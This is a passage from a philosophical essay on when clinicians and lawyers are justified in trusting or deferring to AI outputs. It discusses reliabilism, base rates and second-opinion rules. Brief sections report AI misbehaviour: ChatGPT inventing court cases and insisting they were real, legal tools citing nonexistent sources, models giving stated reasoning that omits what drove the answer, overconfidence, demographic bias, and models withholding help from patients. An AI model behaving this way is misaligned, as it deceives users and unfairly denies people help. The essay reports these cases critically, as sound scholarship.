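Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, took up that problem for computer simulations. They drew on Paul Humphreys's idea of essential epistemic opacity, which they interpret to mean that beings with human limits cannot access and check every relevant step of a computation. If scientists had to check the steps to justify believing a result, they could justify hardly any belief they take from a large simulation. Durán and Formanek therefore treated the simulation as the process in Goldman's account, so that a belief about the results is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation,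 even if nobody can follow the steps.

They disagree with Goldman on a point that matters for Norman. Goldman asks only that the process be reliable, but they also expect researchers to have reasons for thinking that their method of establishing reliability is sound. A hospital that cites a validation study therefore has to be able to defend the study. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of justifications ends.

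*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view to machine learning and makes it stricter. A person is justified in believing an output *if and only if* a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose. Its makers must also have specified, coded and maintained it using what Durán calls reliability indicators. The rival view is transparency, which requires a person to see how the algorithm got from its input to this output and to have reasons to believe that account.

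Reliability here means a propensity to perform well, not only a record of past success. *How to Think about Reliability* (Alston 1995) gives the examples of a thermometer fresh from the assembly line and an atlas that nobody ever opens. Both may be perfectly reliable, because reliability depends on how they would perform if people used them over a suitable range of cases. Goldman compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from it makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck.

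A past record is still the most direct evidence of a propensity, as Alston says, provided the cases were numerous and varied enough to exclude other explanations. Thirty correct forecasts on one quiet Sunday would show little about a model's accuracy on a winter Friday. Durán can therefore largely accept Duede's complaint that past performance alone cannot justify belief in a model's reliability. The indicators are meant to supply the rest of the evidence.

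### Signs of reliability

The most familiar indicators concern technical performance, which covers how developers collected the data, designed the system, handled errors and tested the result. In automated diagnosis, for instance, developers can compare an algorithm's forecast of how a disease will progress with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of it. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients radiation overdoses, failed on nearly all of these points. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, the error messages were cryptic, the operators had too little training to interpret them, and no backup mechanism limited the damage when the software went wrong.

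Developers can also compare models with each other, a method that Durán and Formanek call robustness analysis. One team simulated an epidemic in Italy with two models, one tracking individuals and the other tracking populations linked by travel. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the population model predicted that it would reach 5% to 10% more people. As with Goldman's witnesses, the agreement is some evidence of reliability because the models rest on different assumptions.

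A system can also draw on what researchers in the field already know, which Durán counts under scientific practice. BenevolentAI searched a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs, and identified baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Its users could connect that result with established facts about how the drug acts on cells. Durán contrasts it with a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". The network had an AUC of 0.954. Durán reads this as roughly 95% of faces classified correctly, but AUC measures ranking. Given one photograph picked at random from each group, the network would rate the "criminal" one higher about 95% of the time. On either reading, he denies that the score could justify believing that someone is a criminal. What counts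 as crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network does not draw on research into either.

That verdict is surely right, but it is awkward for a reliabilist. If the network would sort new faces correctly almost every time, its outputs would seem to be justified, with or without any criminology. If it would fail because the two sets of photographs happened to differ in some way that new ones would not, then it is unreliable in the ordinary sense, and the missing science was a warning. Durán doubts that the accuracy would survive a larger and more varied set of faces. It seems best to treat a connection with science as evidence of how a system will perform rather than as a separate requirement, which would exclude useful systems that nobody can yet explain. Durán comes close to this view when he allows that a system that only analyzes data could still deserve belief if clinical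 trials confirmed its suggestions.

The other indicators are social and include debate, replication and acceptance by people competent to judge. After the baricitinib result appeared, Favalli and colleagues warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses and so endanger patients with poor immunity. The team behind the result largely agreed, research continued, and further laboratory tests supported the team's view. The suggestion remained, but with conditions on who should get the drug.

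Debate can expose a fault that isn't visible in a model's accuracy score. Durán describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically accurate. Doctors had assumed that the forecasts were based on the same care for everyone, but in the records care varied with the patient's background. Asthma patients may have done well *because* hospitals treated them more carefully. If so, a doctor who sent them home because of the forecast would remove the cause of the good results. Somebody had to notice how the model treated asthma, because it was right about these records and more testing on the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

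Durán acknowledges that he gives no weights for the indicators and no rule for cases where they conflict. Durán and Formanek had at least ranked validation above expert judgement in most cases, because an expert's opinion can be idiosyncratic. A hospital with a good validation study and a sceptical medical staff would still have to decide for itself which should count for more.

### Right about which patients?

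An algorithm is reliable if its outputs are true "most of the time", but whether it meets that standard depends heavily on which outputs one counts. Suppose a system for detecting a disease has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, meaning that it flags 90% of the patients who have the disease and clears 90% of those who don't. A general practice uses it on 1,000 patients, 2% of whom have the disease, and a specialist clinic uses it on 1,000 patients, 30% of whom have it.

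| | General practice (2% ill) | Specialist clinic (30% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients it flags | 18 of 20 | 270 of 300 |
| Healthy patients it flags | 98 of 980 | 70 of 700 |
| Flags that are right | 18 of 116, about 16% | 270 of 340, about 79% |
| Clearances that are right | 882 of 884, about 99.8% | 630 of 660, about 95% |
| All outputs that are right | 90% | 90% |

The system is right about 90% of patients in both places. But a doctor who believes every flag will be right about four times in five at the clinic and only about one time in six at the practice, where 980 healthy people generate far more false alarms than the 20 ill people generate correct ones. By Goldman's standard, believing the flags is a reliable habit at the clinic but not at the practice. Overall accuracy doesn't measure how reliable the flags are. A program that cleared everybody would be right about 98% of the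 practice's patients and would never find a case.

The flag is still evidence of illness in the practice. In both the practice and the clinic, the system is nine times as likely to flag an ill patient as a healthy one. Goldman uses this ratio to measure how far a source's word should change the hearer's belief. Here it raises the probability of disease from 2% to 16% for the practice doctor and from 30% to 79% for the clinic doctor. The two flags are equally strong evidence, but they support different conclusions because the doctors had different reasons to suspect the disease beforehand.

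Philosophers have long raised a general version of this difficulty against reliabilism, and its standard statement is Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. Any belief comes from a process that belongs to many types. Feldman's example, which Alston quotes, is his belief that it is sunny today, which comes from perception, from vision, and from a process that occurs on a Wednesday. These types are not equally reliable. If the type is so narrow that it has a single member, every true belief counts as justified, but if it is as broad as "inference", the conclusions of good and bad reasoning count as equally justified.

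The 82-year-old man likewise belongs to the classes of emergency patients, patients over 80, and breathless men over 80 who improved after treatment. The Dutch model's poor record with young adults shows that the choice of class changes the answer. Even the day of the week might matter in a hospital that admits people differently at weekends, though Feldman thought it obviously irrelevant to his belief about the sun.

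Alston replies to Feldman that psychological facts settle which type a process belongs to. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, identifies the type by the complete algorithm and the values of all the variables that affect the processing. He was writing about minds, but his proposal looks easier to apply to software, because engineers can write down its algorithm. However, it would not separate the clinic from the practice, since the same algorithm runs in both with the same settings. Alston sees this problem for perception, which yields mostly truths in the situations where people ordinarily use it but would do much worse in others that someone could arrange. The relevant class therefore has to be defined partly by the circumstances of use. A sensible choice is often the narrowest group of patients that shares the features known to affect the errors and is still large enough to count, but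 nobody can make that choice by reading the code.

So moving a system to a new population can change its reliability even if the software stays the same. If the clinic recommended the system based on its own experience, the practice would expect four in five flags to be correct, but only one in six would be. Sensitivity and specificity can also change, for instance if the new patients are at an earlier stage of the disease. Durán's example of software that may be reliable only locally is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He says its results were accurate for patients in the United States, but notes reports that IBM's claims were inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched what local clinicians thought best. As with the Dutch model, disagreement with clinicians doesn't necessarily mean the system was wrong,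 but a hospital in Copenhagen would need to find out whether it was before relying on the American results.

### From the test to the job

A model's reliability can fall as much when the task changes as when the patients change. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) reports a medical example from Griot et al. (2025), who tested whether language models could detect when the correct answer was missing from the options and identify gaps in their knowledge. Models that scored highly on standard medical questions did not necessarily do well on either. The test was still an exam, but the missing answers made it more like clinical work, where a doctor's list of possible diagnoses may not include the right one.

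Lawyers already buy AI research tools that link their answers to legal sources to keep them accurate. Magesh et al. (2025) evaluated three of these tools, Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and found that they gave hallucinated answers to between 17% and 33% of the queries. Some answers cited sources that did not exist. Others cited a real source that did not support the claim, which is harder to catch because the lawyer has to read the case and work out what the court decided. The percentages apply to the versions and queries that Magesh et al. tested, and a lawyer's own questions may be easier or harder.

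Sometimes the scoring itself is at fault. For a benchmark called IatroBench, Gringras (2026) collected 3,600 answers from six leading models to 60 clinical scenarios, and counted harm from withheld help as well as from dangerous advice. A physician rated some answers harmful for withholding help, and a language model acting as judge found no such harm in 73% of them. A developer who relied on that judge would have recorded the system as safe. None of these studies followed real patients or clients, so they don't show how often people came to harm. They do show that a high, genuine score can measure something other than how well a system does its job.

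### Reliable enough to believe, but not to act on

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied computational reliabilism to medicine and started an exchange in the Journal of Medical Ethics. They first argued against transparency. To make an opaque algorithm understandable, developers often add a second program that displays its workings, such as in a heatmap or a decision tree. But the second program is also an algorithm, and it may leave out important variables or group things misleadingly, so users need a reason to trust its display just as they needed one to trust the original algorithm.

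This is a good argument against taking an explanation at face value, but reliabilism has a regress of its own, as Durán and Formanek conceded, although a chain of tests can at least end in something people can observe, such as whether the patient came back ill. The argument also doesn't apply to models simple enough to read directly, such as a short points score. Cynthia Rudin has argued for excluding black boxes from sensitive fields such as medicine. Durán and Jongsma suspect that insisting on interpretable algorithms would defeat the purpose of having AI, but that would be true only where the simpler model does noticeably worse.

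Durán and Jongsma's main thesis is that an algorithm's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its result without justifying her in acting on it. To be justified in acting, she also has to deliberate, usually with the patient. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk that a premature baby will develop late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the forecast and put safety first. Patients also differ in what they want from treatment, and some care more about avoiding suffering than about living as long as possible.

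Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, accept the distinction but doubt that its two sides stay separate in medicine. Even a system that only diagnoses may contain a view of what a normal or healthy body is. If a black box recommends a course of chemotherapy, the patient and the clinician can't find out whether the recommendation depends on assumptions about how much pain is tolerable or how much a longer life is worth. The deliberation Durán and Jongsma want would then begin after the system had settled some of the questions.

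Véliz and colleagues also found an apparent contradiction. Durán and Jongsma say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but elsewhere in the article they call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Véliz and colleagues also wonder whether being able to retrace a recommendation might protect clinicians from trusting the system too much.

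Their most concrete objection is that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable as circumstances change. For example, an algorithm might correctly learn that patients from a certain postcode often have a severe form of cancer because of a toxic factory there. When a scan is ambiguous, it favours the serious diagnosis for those patients. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm still favours that diagnosis, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have done any harm. Nobody notices, because a patient who has had an unnecessary operation looks just like one whom the operation saved. Véliz and colleagues hold that the indicators of computational reliabilism could not reveal this error and that only randomised controlled trials could.

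In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) answer several commentaries. They insist that computational reliabilism is a genuine alternative to transparency and does not require anyone to look inside the algorithm. Others can add to its list of reliability indicators, for example with a measure of how uncertain the system is about each output. They agree that the place of black boxes in clinical work is an open question, and describe medical AI as a socio-technical system in which the physicians' competence matters as well as the software. Physicians don't need to be programmers, but they should understand the input data and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable.

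The reply does not explain the word "necessary", though calling the view an alternative to transparency implies dropping the word, and Durán's later definition omits it. The reply also does not address the factory or trials. The framework could include both, since a hospital could count regular re-testing and trial results among its indicators. "Only" may also be too strong, because a hospital that noticed the factory closing could check patients from that postcode without a trial. But the example does show that a belief can lose its justification while the software, the staff and the validation certificate stay the same.

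The objection about hidden values is harder to answer. Durán and Jongsma had written that the problem is a lack of choice, not opacity, and that systems should rank suitable treatments and list their risks so that patients can choose. But any ranking depends on how benefits are weighed against harms, and a patient who doesn't know the weighting can choose the second treatment without knowing why it isn't first. Explaining the weighting, though, takes much less than an account of the whole computation. The 50% threshold in the Dutch model is a value judgement of this kind, and a hospital can publish the threshold and the reasons for it even if nobody can explain how the model reached 71%.

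### What inspection adds

A lawyer or doctor cannot tell from a system's proven error rate whether the particular output in front of her is wrong, because the rate describes a whole class of outputs. Karnatak and colleagues start from this problem. They argue that relying on a generative system's output is warranted only if the system is accurate and also meets three other conditions, and that doing well on one cannot make up for failing another.

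The condition called epistemic humility requires the system to signal its limits in a form the user can act on, and to keep doing so when the user presses it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, two lawyers submitted a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said they were. The court sanctioned the lawyers and their firm. A warning with the first answer might have helped, but it would have been of little use if the system dropped it when the lawyer asked again.

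Epistemic access means that the user can inspect, question and contest the basis of an output in practice. A citation alone is not enough, as the legal research tools show, because the cited case can be real and still not support the claim. The remaining condition, resistance to epistemic injustice, requires the system not to discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are. In IatroBench's motivating example, a psychiatrist asking how to reduce a drug dose safely received detailed guidance, while a patient with the same clinical problem received a generic referral. Karnatak and colleagues also cite an audit by Wilson and Caliskan (2024), who gave three models the same résumés under different names. Across 27 comparisons of models and occupations, the models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1%.

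A reliabilist could accept much of this on her own terms. If a system flags its doubtful answers, the rest are more reliable as a group, and the user can believe only those. If changing a candidate's name changes the ranking, the ranking partly reflects something other than qualifications, which is a defeater for anyone using it to find the best candidate. Wilson and Caliskan discovered this without looking inside the models, by changing one input, keeping the rest the same and observing the output. Entering one patient twice, with and without asthma, would reveal the asthma problem in the same way.

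Access to a tool's sources lets users check an answer themselves instead of relying on the tool's error rate, however low it is. A lawyer whose tool gets a quarter of its answers wrong shouldn't believe any of them unchecked, but if she can open the cited case and read the passage, she has the court's own words. This access is most useful when the tool is moderately reliable and its answers are quick to verify. It adds little when the tool is extremely reliable, and if checking takes as long as doing the research, the tool has saved the lawyer no time.

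For that reason, the claim that all three conditions are *necessary* seems too strong, at least for a well-tested system with a narrow task. Karnatak and colleagues soften it by aiming the framework mainly at generative systems in high-stakes work and by letting the threshold for each condition vary with the context. They also say that they offer no way to measure whether a system has passed. But if the thresholds can vary that much, it is hard to imagine a case that would disprove the claim.

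AVA-AI, which answers policy questions from a collection of reports, shows how difficult it is in practice to have a system decline to answer when its evidence is weak. More than 2,200 professionals in 116 countries have used it. When the collection held about 50 reports, AVA-AI declined 40% to 70% of the time, and users concluded that it wasn't much good. Once the collection had grown to over 4,000 World Bank reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users began to read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was lacking. Karnatak also led the study of this system, so an independent check would be welcome.

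### Do people ask more of machines than of experts?

People accept the doctor's judgment that the man needs a bed without inspecting the workings of her brain. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli et al., who reject the assumptions that medical AI must meet a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. Zohny, in *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, adds that clinicians depend on tacit expertise and mental shortcuts that they often can't spell out. Patients accept this because they trust clinicians' training and professional norms, and because clinicians will usually explain their thinking when asked.

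Zohny thinks some AI systems now do that part better. His example is AMIE, a Google system for medical conversations, which writes out its reasoning step by step and cites clinical guidelines. He calls this reasoning transparency and distinguishes it from insight into the system's internal workings. In a blinded study, reviewers found AMIE's treatment recommendations in line with guidelines 89% to 93% of the time over three visits, compared with 75% to 81% for primary care physicians. When asked which care plan they would want for themselves or their family, the reviewers chose AMIE's in 42% of cases and the physician's in 8%, and had no preference in the rest. However, the patients were simulated. Agreement with guidelines is also a measure that suits a system built to cite them, and it doesn't show whether patients would get better.

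Anyone who rejects AI systems merely for being opaque is applying a double standard, but that doesn't mean the same evidence should satisfy us for both doctors and AI systems. Because doctors differ, one doctor's quirk affects her own patients, and a colleague may well notice it. A widely used model repeats its quirk in every hospital that installs it. People also know roughly how tiredness or overconfidence affects a doctor's judgement, but that knowledge doesn't help them predict how a model will go wrong. These are reasons to test AI systems more widely than we test doctors, and perhaps to test doctors more than we do now.

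Written-out reasoning closes the gap only if it reports what produced the answer. Zohny cites work by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggesting that reasoning models' stated thoughts look clear and coherent, but their final answers may depend on cues or shortcuts that the thoughts don't mention. For example, the doctor might enter the man's case twice, adding the second time that a senior consultant favours admission. If the answer changes from "home" to "admit" and the written reasoning mentions only his oxygen level, it has left out what changed the answer.

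Zohny points out that people do something similar when they sincerely give reasons they thought of afterwards. This similarity gives the doctor no better grounds for believing the model's account of itself. A system's stated confidence is no safer to rely on. Xiong et al. (2024), cited by Karnatak and colleagues, found that language models tend to express high certainty whether or not they are right.

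Written reasoning may still improve the answers. Zohny reports that in AMIE's setting, models that reasoned step by step hallucinated in 0.7% of cases, compared with more than 5% for models that did not. A reliabilist can count that in the system's favour without believing that the steps accurately show how the model reached its answer.

A citation can be useful to the doctor even if it doesn't accurately show how the model reached its suggestion. If she opens the cited guideline and finds that it recommends admission for a man in her patient's condition, she has a good reason to admit him, even if the model added the citation after choosing "admit".

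## Should the suggestion replace the user's own judgement or be weighed with it?

The doctor leans towards sending the 82-year-old man home, but the AI system suggests admitting him. Suppose the hospital has tested the system properly, and she accepts that it is right about such patients more often than she is. She still has reasons for sending him home, chiefly that he is breathing easily and has been walking unaided. Should those reasons still affect her decision?

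Zagzebski argues that a human authority's verdict should replace the hearer's own reasons, a view philosophers call preemption. The doctor can still remember that the man walked unaided, but she gives that fact no weight in deciding what to believe. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the same view about software "AI preemptionism". He rejects it in favour of a total evidence view, which treats the output as one strong reason to weigh with the others.

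### The track-record argument

The case for replacing the user's judgement with the suggestion is mostly arithmetic. Suppose, as an invented example, that a doctor and an AI system each judge which patients need a bed, and half of them do. The doctor is right about 80% of patients and the system about 90%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 patients, both are right about 720 and both are wrong about 20. They disagree on the other 260, and the system is right about 180 of those (69%).

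If a clinician always follows the system, she will be right about 900 patients. If she sides with herself in a random half of their disagreements, she will be right about only 850. Lange argues in much these terms that when a source reliably outperforms you, any compromise between its verdict and yours risks making you less accurate, so the responsible course is to drop your own reasons. He adds that software doesn't get tired and isn't subject to social or economic pressures, though the company that sells it is.

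*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses a similar conclusion from Bjerring and Busch, who hold that a doctor who meets her epistemic obligations will align her verdict with that of a superior system. Bjerring and Busch do not welcome this, because they think it conflicts with patient-centred care.

The figure of 850 depends on her picking the disagreements at random. She could do better if she had some sense of when she was likely to be right, but to beat the system she would have to choose the right side in more than 69% of the disagreements. The track-record argument is therefore conclusive only for someone who knows nothing about a disagreement beyond the two error rates.

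### Three objections to preemption

Lange takes three objections from the debate about human authorities and argues that AI makes each of them worse.

One objection to preemptionism, the view that the suggestion should replace the user's own judgement, is that an authority can miss a reason that the layperson has. A user of an AI system may overlook this because the system's record is so good, and its workings so hard to see, that she assumes it has already taken her reasons into account. A preemptionist can reply that if the system often lacks relevant facts, the resulting mistakes are already included in its 10% error rate, which is still lower than the doctor's.

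But that rate is an average, and the doctor knows which patient she is treating. Suppose that for 100 of the 1,000 patients she knows something important that the record lacks. She is right for 95 of these patients, and the system is right for 60. For the other 900, the system is right for 840. If she uses her own judgement for the 100 and follows the system for the rest, she will be right for 935 patients, compared with 900 if she always follows the system.

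She can easily lose that gain, because she has to recognise the 100 patients. If she also overrides the system for 150 ordinary patients, about whom she is right 80% of the time, the total falls to 915. If she does so for 300, it falls to 895, which is worse than if she had never overridden the system. The objection therefore shows that a doctor should not be banned from using her own reasons, but using them helps only if she is fairly good at telling when she knows something the system's data lack.

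Another objection, from Jennifer Lackey, is that preemption can trap people in corrupt communities. A cult member who has set aside her own reasons has little left to help her notice that the leader is wrong. Lange thinks AI systems make such traps harder to detect, because they can shape what people see and don't show the hesitation or incoherence that can reveal a bad human adviser. This concern fits a social media feed or a chatbot better than the admission model, which doesn't choose what the doctor reads. Weighing the evidence may not solve the problem either, because someone whose other reasons came from the same source would be counting that source twice.

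The remaining objection is that preemption detaches a belief from the reasons that supported it and may not replace them. A human expert can usually give some reasons, but a black box gives only an output. The doctor would believe that the man needs a bed without knowing why. She would mainly lose understanding, and her accuracy that night might not suffer. She would notice the loss when a new blood result arrived and she had to judge whether "admit" still made sense.

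### Deferring by default

Lange proposes that users should defer to a system they have good grounds to recognise as an authority, unless any of four defeaters is present.

| Defeater | How it might arise for the doctor | Can a preemptionist accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| The question is outside the domain in which developers or hospitals have validated the system | The patient is 22, and the model does badly with young adults | Yes, because the system is not an authority on her |
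| The system shows systematic bias or recurring errors | The hospital finds that it marks people who live alone for admission even when they are well | Yes, for the same reason |
| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | A geriatrician with an excellent record has examined the man and would send him home | Probably, because two authorities conflict |
| The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account | The man's daughter will stay with him all week, which nobody has recorded | Not if the output replaces all her reasons |

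When no defeater is present, the doctor ends up believing exactly what a preemptionist would. The views also lead to the same belief when either of two defeaters is present, because preemptionism as Lange defines it applies only to recognised authorities within their domain. A system that has never worked for young adults isn't an authority on them, so its suggestions about them don't preempt the doctor's reasons.

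The main difference is in the last row, where a fact about the patient counts against the output. *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare* (Hirmiz, 2024) gives an example. A system might treat a trans woman's high oestrogen level as a symptom and recommend lowering it, although she is taking oestrogen deliberately. A doctor who had set aside her own reasons would have no grounds to object.

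Even so, Lange's rule is narrower than the total evidence view he names it after. He defines that view as integrating the output with the user's independent reasons, but under his rule she defers unless the system probably missed her reasons. In practice, this is preemption with an exception for missing facts. The man's oxygen level is in his record, so if she finds it reassuring and the model still computes 71%, she defers to the model.

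A thorough total evidence view would also count the doctor's own reading. Among the 1,000 patients, she and the system are right 97% of the time when they agree, but the system is right only 69% of the time when they disagree. A doctor who counts both verdicts will therefore be much more confident when they agree. A strict preemptionist gives her own verdict no weight, so she should be 90% confident in either case. Both doctors might follow the system every time and be right about the same 900 patients, but only the one who counts her own verdict knows which 260 decisions are doubtful, and so which patients to examine again. This seems the best argument for weighing, because it holds even if the doctor never does better than the system on any kind of patient.

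Lange doesn't expect the default to apply often, because he thinks few current systems will easily qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system needs sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to detect defeaters (reasons to doubt its output). He considers narrow medical imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation among the closest to qualifying. For most other systems, his account gives the doctor no general duty to defer.

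### Asking a second doctor

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement", under which the doctor first makes her own diagnosis. She proceeds if the system's diagnosis matches hers, but must ask another physician if it contradicts hers. In a shorter piece, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, they describe that physician as breaking the tie.

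Hospitals already use second opinions in this way. In German breast cancer screening, an expert automatically checks the first physician's diagnosis, partly because physicians' diagnoses vary considerably and partly because false alarms and missed cancers are both very harmful. Under the rule, an AI system could do this check, and a second human would be needed only when the AI's output conflicted with the first diagnosis.

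Suppose the second doctor is also right 80% of the time and judges independently of both the first doctor and the system. She is right in 208 of the 260 disagreements. The first doctor and the system were both right about another 720 patients, so the rule gives the right answer for 928 patients, or 92.8%. The rule therefore does better than always following the system, although each doctor is less accurate than the system.

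| Procedure | Right about, of 1,000 patients | Requests to other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor decides alone | 800 | 0 |
| Two doctors decide, with a third if they differ, and no system | 896 | 1,320 |
| Always follow the system | 900 | 0 |
| Rule of disagreement, with an independent second doctor | 928 | 260 |
| Rule of disagreement, but the second doctor repeats the first one's verdict | 800 | 260 |
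| Rule of disagreement, but the first doctor is also wrong wherever the system is wrong | 880 | 100 |
| Rule of disagreement, but the first doctor copies the system | 900 | 0 |

The hospital needs about nine second opinions for each additional patient it gets right, compared with always following the system. That may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but not for assigning a bed that another patient could have tomorrow.

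The rule also has a limit, because always following the system does better once its accuracy exceeds about 94%. A doctor who is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to say "admit" when a patient needs a bed as when he doesn't, so two independent doctors who agree shift the odds by a factor of 16. A system with 90% accuracy shifts them by a factor of nine, so the two doctors outweigh it. At about 94% accuracy the system's factor also reaches 16, and above that the system outweighs the doctors.

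Hirmiz objects that the rule wastes the system's output when the system is right and both doctors are wrong, which is where it could be most useful. In the example, the two doctors jointly overrule the system for 100 patients. They are wrong about 36 of them but right about 64, so following the system in these cases would do more harm than good. With a system that is right 95% of the time, following it when both doctors disagree would do more good than harm. A hospital should therefore recalculate whenever it installs a better version.

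Independence matters even more than accuracy here. If the second doctor hears "he looks fine to me" before she examines the man, she may just repeat it. If she always does, the rule is no better than the first doctor alone. The hospital would do better to follow the system once she repeats the first doctor's verdict in more than about 22% of the disagreements.

Kempt and Nagel foresee another way the rule could fail. The doctor may look at the system's diagnosis first and work backwards to one of her own that fits. Her diagnosis then always matches the system's, nobody calls the second doctor, and the hospital defers fully to the system without having decided to. To prevent this, they suggest software that shows its diagnosis only after the doctor has committed to her own, and they also rely on doctors to behave ethically. The Dutch admission model usually produced its label long before clinicians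 made their decision, so a hospital using the rule would have to hide the label until then and would lose much of the benefit of an early forecast.

### What agreement is worth

The rule requires another physician only when the doctor and the system disagree. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, think this is a mistake. Two doctors may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, and they find this out only by comparing their reasons. A doctor can't do this with an opaque system, so agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. Jongsma and Sand conclude that the rule would have to require another physician in both cases. Diagnosis would then take even longer than before, which might be a good reason to reject the rule.

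According to Pozzi and colleagues, Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "false confirmation" for cases where a clinician and an AI system agree and are both wrong. This can make the clinician more confident in the mistake and less likely to question the output.

Hirmiz replies with a story about a couple choosing a wedding cake. Both prefer the red velvet, one for its sweetness and the other for its texture, and it would be silly to order a different cake because their reasons differ. The comparison is rather weak, because the couple only have to like the cake, whereas a doctor and a system can agree on a diagnosis and both be wrong. A better reply is that agreement is usually stronger evidence when two sources reach it by different routes, as with Goldman's witnesses. Different reasons are a problem only if one of the routes is unreliable.

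How often the doctor and the system agree on a wrong answer depends on whether their errors overlap. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 20 of the 740 patients on whom they agree, or fewer than 3%. A tie-breaking doctor couldn't change those outcomes, because two of the three verdicts already agree, unless she could reopen the case and persuade the first doctor. But if the first doctor is also wrong wherever the system is wrong, they agree wrongly about 100 of 900 patients, or 11%. The tie-breaking rule then gives 88% accuracy, which is worse than following the system.

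The Dutch model, which learned from doctors' own decisions, may be closer to the second situation. To find out, a hospital could have an independent physician review a random sample of the cases where the doctor and the model agree, and extend the checks to other patients only if the sample contained many shared mistakes. This would keep most of the time saved and still answer the part of Jongsma and Sand's objection that concerns accuracy.

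### Disagreeing with something that has no reasons

Kempt and Nagel give another argument for calling a second human, one that doesn't depend on accuracy. When two doctors disagree, each can explain how she weighed the evidence, and one may persuade the other. Philosophers call this peer disagreement because the two are equally well placed to judge. Kempt and Nagel adopt the view that a doctor should give a peer's opinion the same weight as her own and become less confident when the two differ. They argue that a system isn't a peer because it doesn't respond to reasons. The doctor might be able to change its settings until the output looks sensible, but then she would only be confirming what she already thought.

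Tools that show which features most influenced an output don't remove the difficulty, in their view. The doctor has to interpret the features using her own assumptions, so they give her additional evidence rather than an independent explanation. She still can't dismiss the output or argue with it.

To show why the doctor shouldn't simply adopt the suggestion, they imagine a colleague with a precise record who gives a conflicting second opinion and dies before the two can discuss it. They wouldn't allow the first doctor to adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. The story is more convincing about responsibility than about evidence, because the colleague's written opinion, like the forecasts of the bankrupt company's model, is as good a guide to the patient as it was before. It should still make the first doctor less sure of her own diagnosis,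 and asking someone else is a sensible response.

In *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) allow that people can disagree with a system under some conditions. They describe a physician who uses a system for second opinions on breast cancer. With one patient, the conflict arises because she copies down the wrong treatment history. With another, the system malfunctions, misreading the images and classing a woman who reports no symptoms as having very late-stage cancer. With a third, the physician finds no cancer and the system flags an early stage, but neither has made an obvious error. If she can see how the evidence could have led to the system's result, they call this a "meaningful disagreement". Otherwise, they compare it to disagreeing with a parrot, which repeats a sentence without representing what it means.

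This is a useful way of sorting conflicts, though the doctor often won't know at first which kind she has. It also combines two meanings of "disagree". If a thermometer reads 39 degrees but the patient's forehead doesn't feel feverish to the nurse, the nurse can't debate with the thermometer but should measure again. An output that is reliable and partly independent of the doctor can conflict with her view, and should reduce her confidence, even if it gives no reasons. She needs reasons to find out why the two differ.

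Kempt and colleagues accept part of this. They give the physician the last word, but she must justify rejecting a diagnosis from the system that is at least reasonable. Being willing to take the blame isn't enough, just as it wouldn't entitle her to ignore a colleague. Hirmiz reaches a similar position by arguing that the system is not the doctor's superior, peer or inferior. It has more data than she has but lacks understanding, so Hirmiz calls it an "epistemic nudge", which the doctor should take seriously but not follow automatically.

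Hirmiz's "rule of nudge" therefore lets the doctor's response depend on the circumstances. In a dangerous case, she might consult several experts. If the worst result would be a slight delay in recovery and her own plan had little chance of working, she might try the system's recommendation. Even when two doctors agree to reject the output, they might report it for further research. The rule gives the doctor less guidance than a tie-break does, but the reporting is a good idea. When the right answer later becomes known, a hospital that records the outputs its doctors overruled can learn whether the system has become accurate enough to outweigh two doctors.

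### When there are more than two answers

The calculation assumes a yes-or-no question with a right answer. Pozzi and colleagues object that choosing a treatment is seldom like that. In their example, a 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. A hypothetical system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr Parker would give no drug and watch the patient closely. Clinical guidelines do not settle which option is better.

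Calling a second doctor may not help here. Such clots need prompt treatment, and the second doctor might recommend a third option, such as a drug that dissolves clots, which would leave three opinions and no majority. Pozzi and colleagues don't think doctors should simply overrule the system either. They cite the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in England, which seriously injured five people after someone overruled a computerised safety system.

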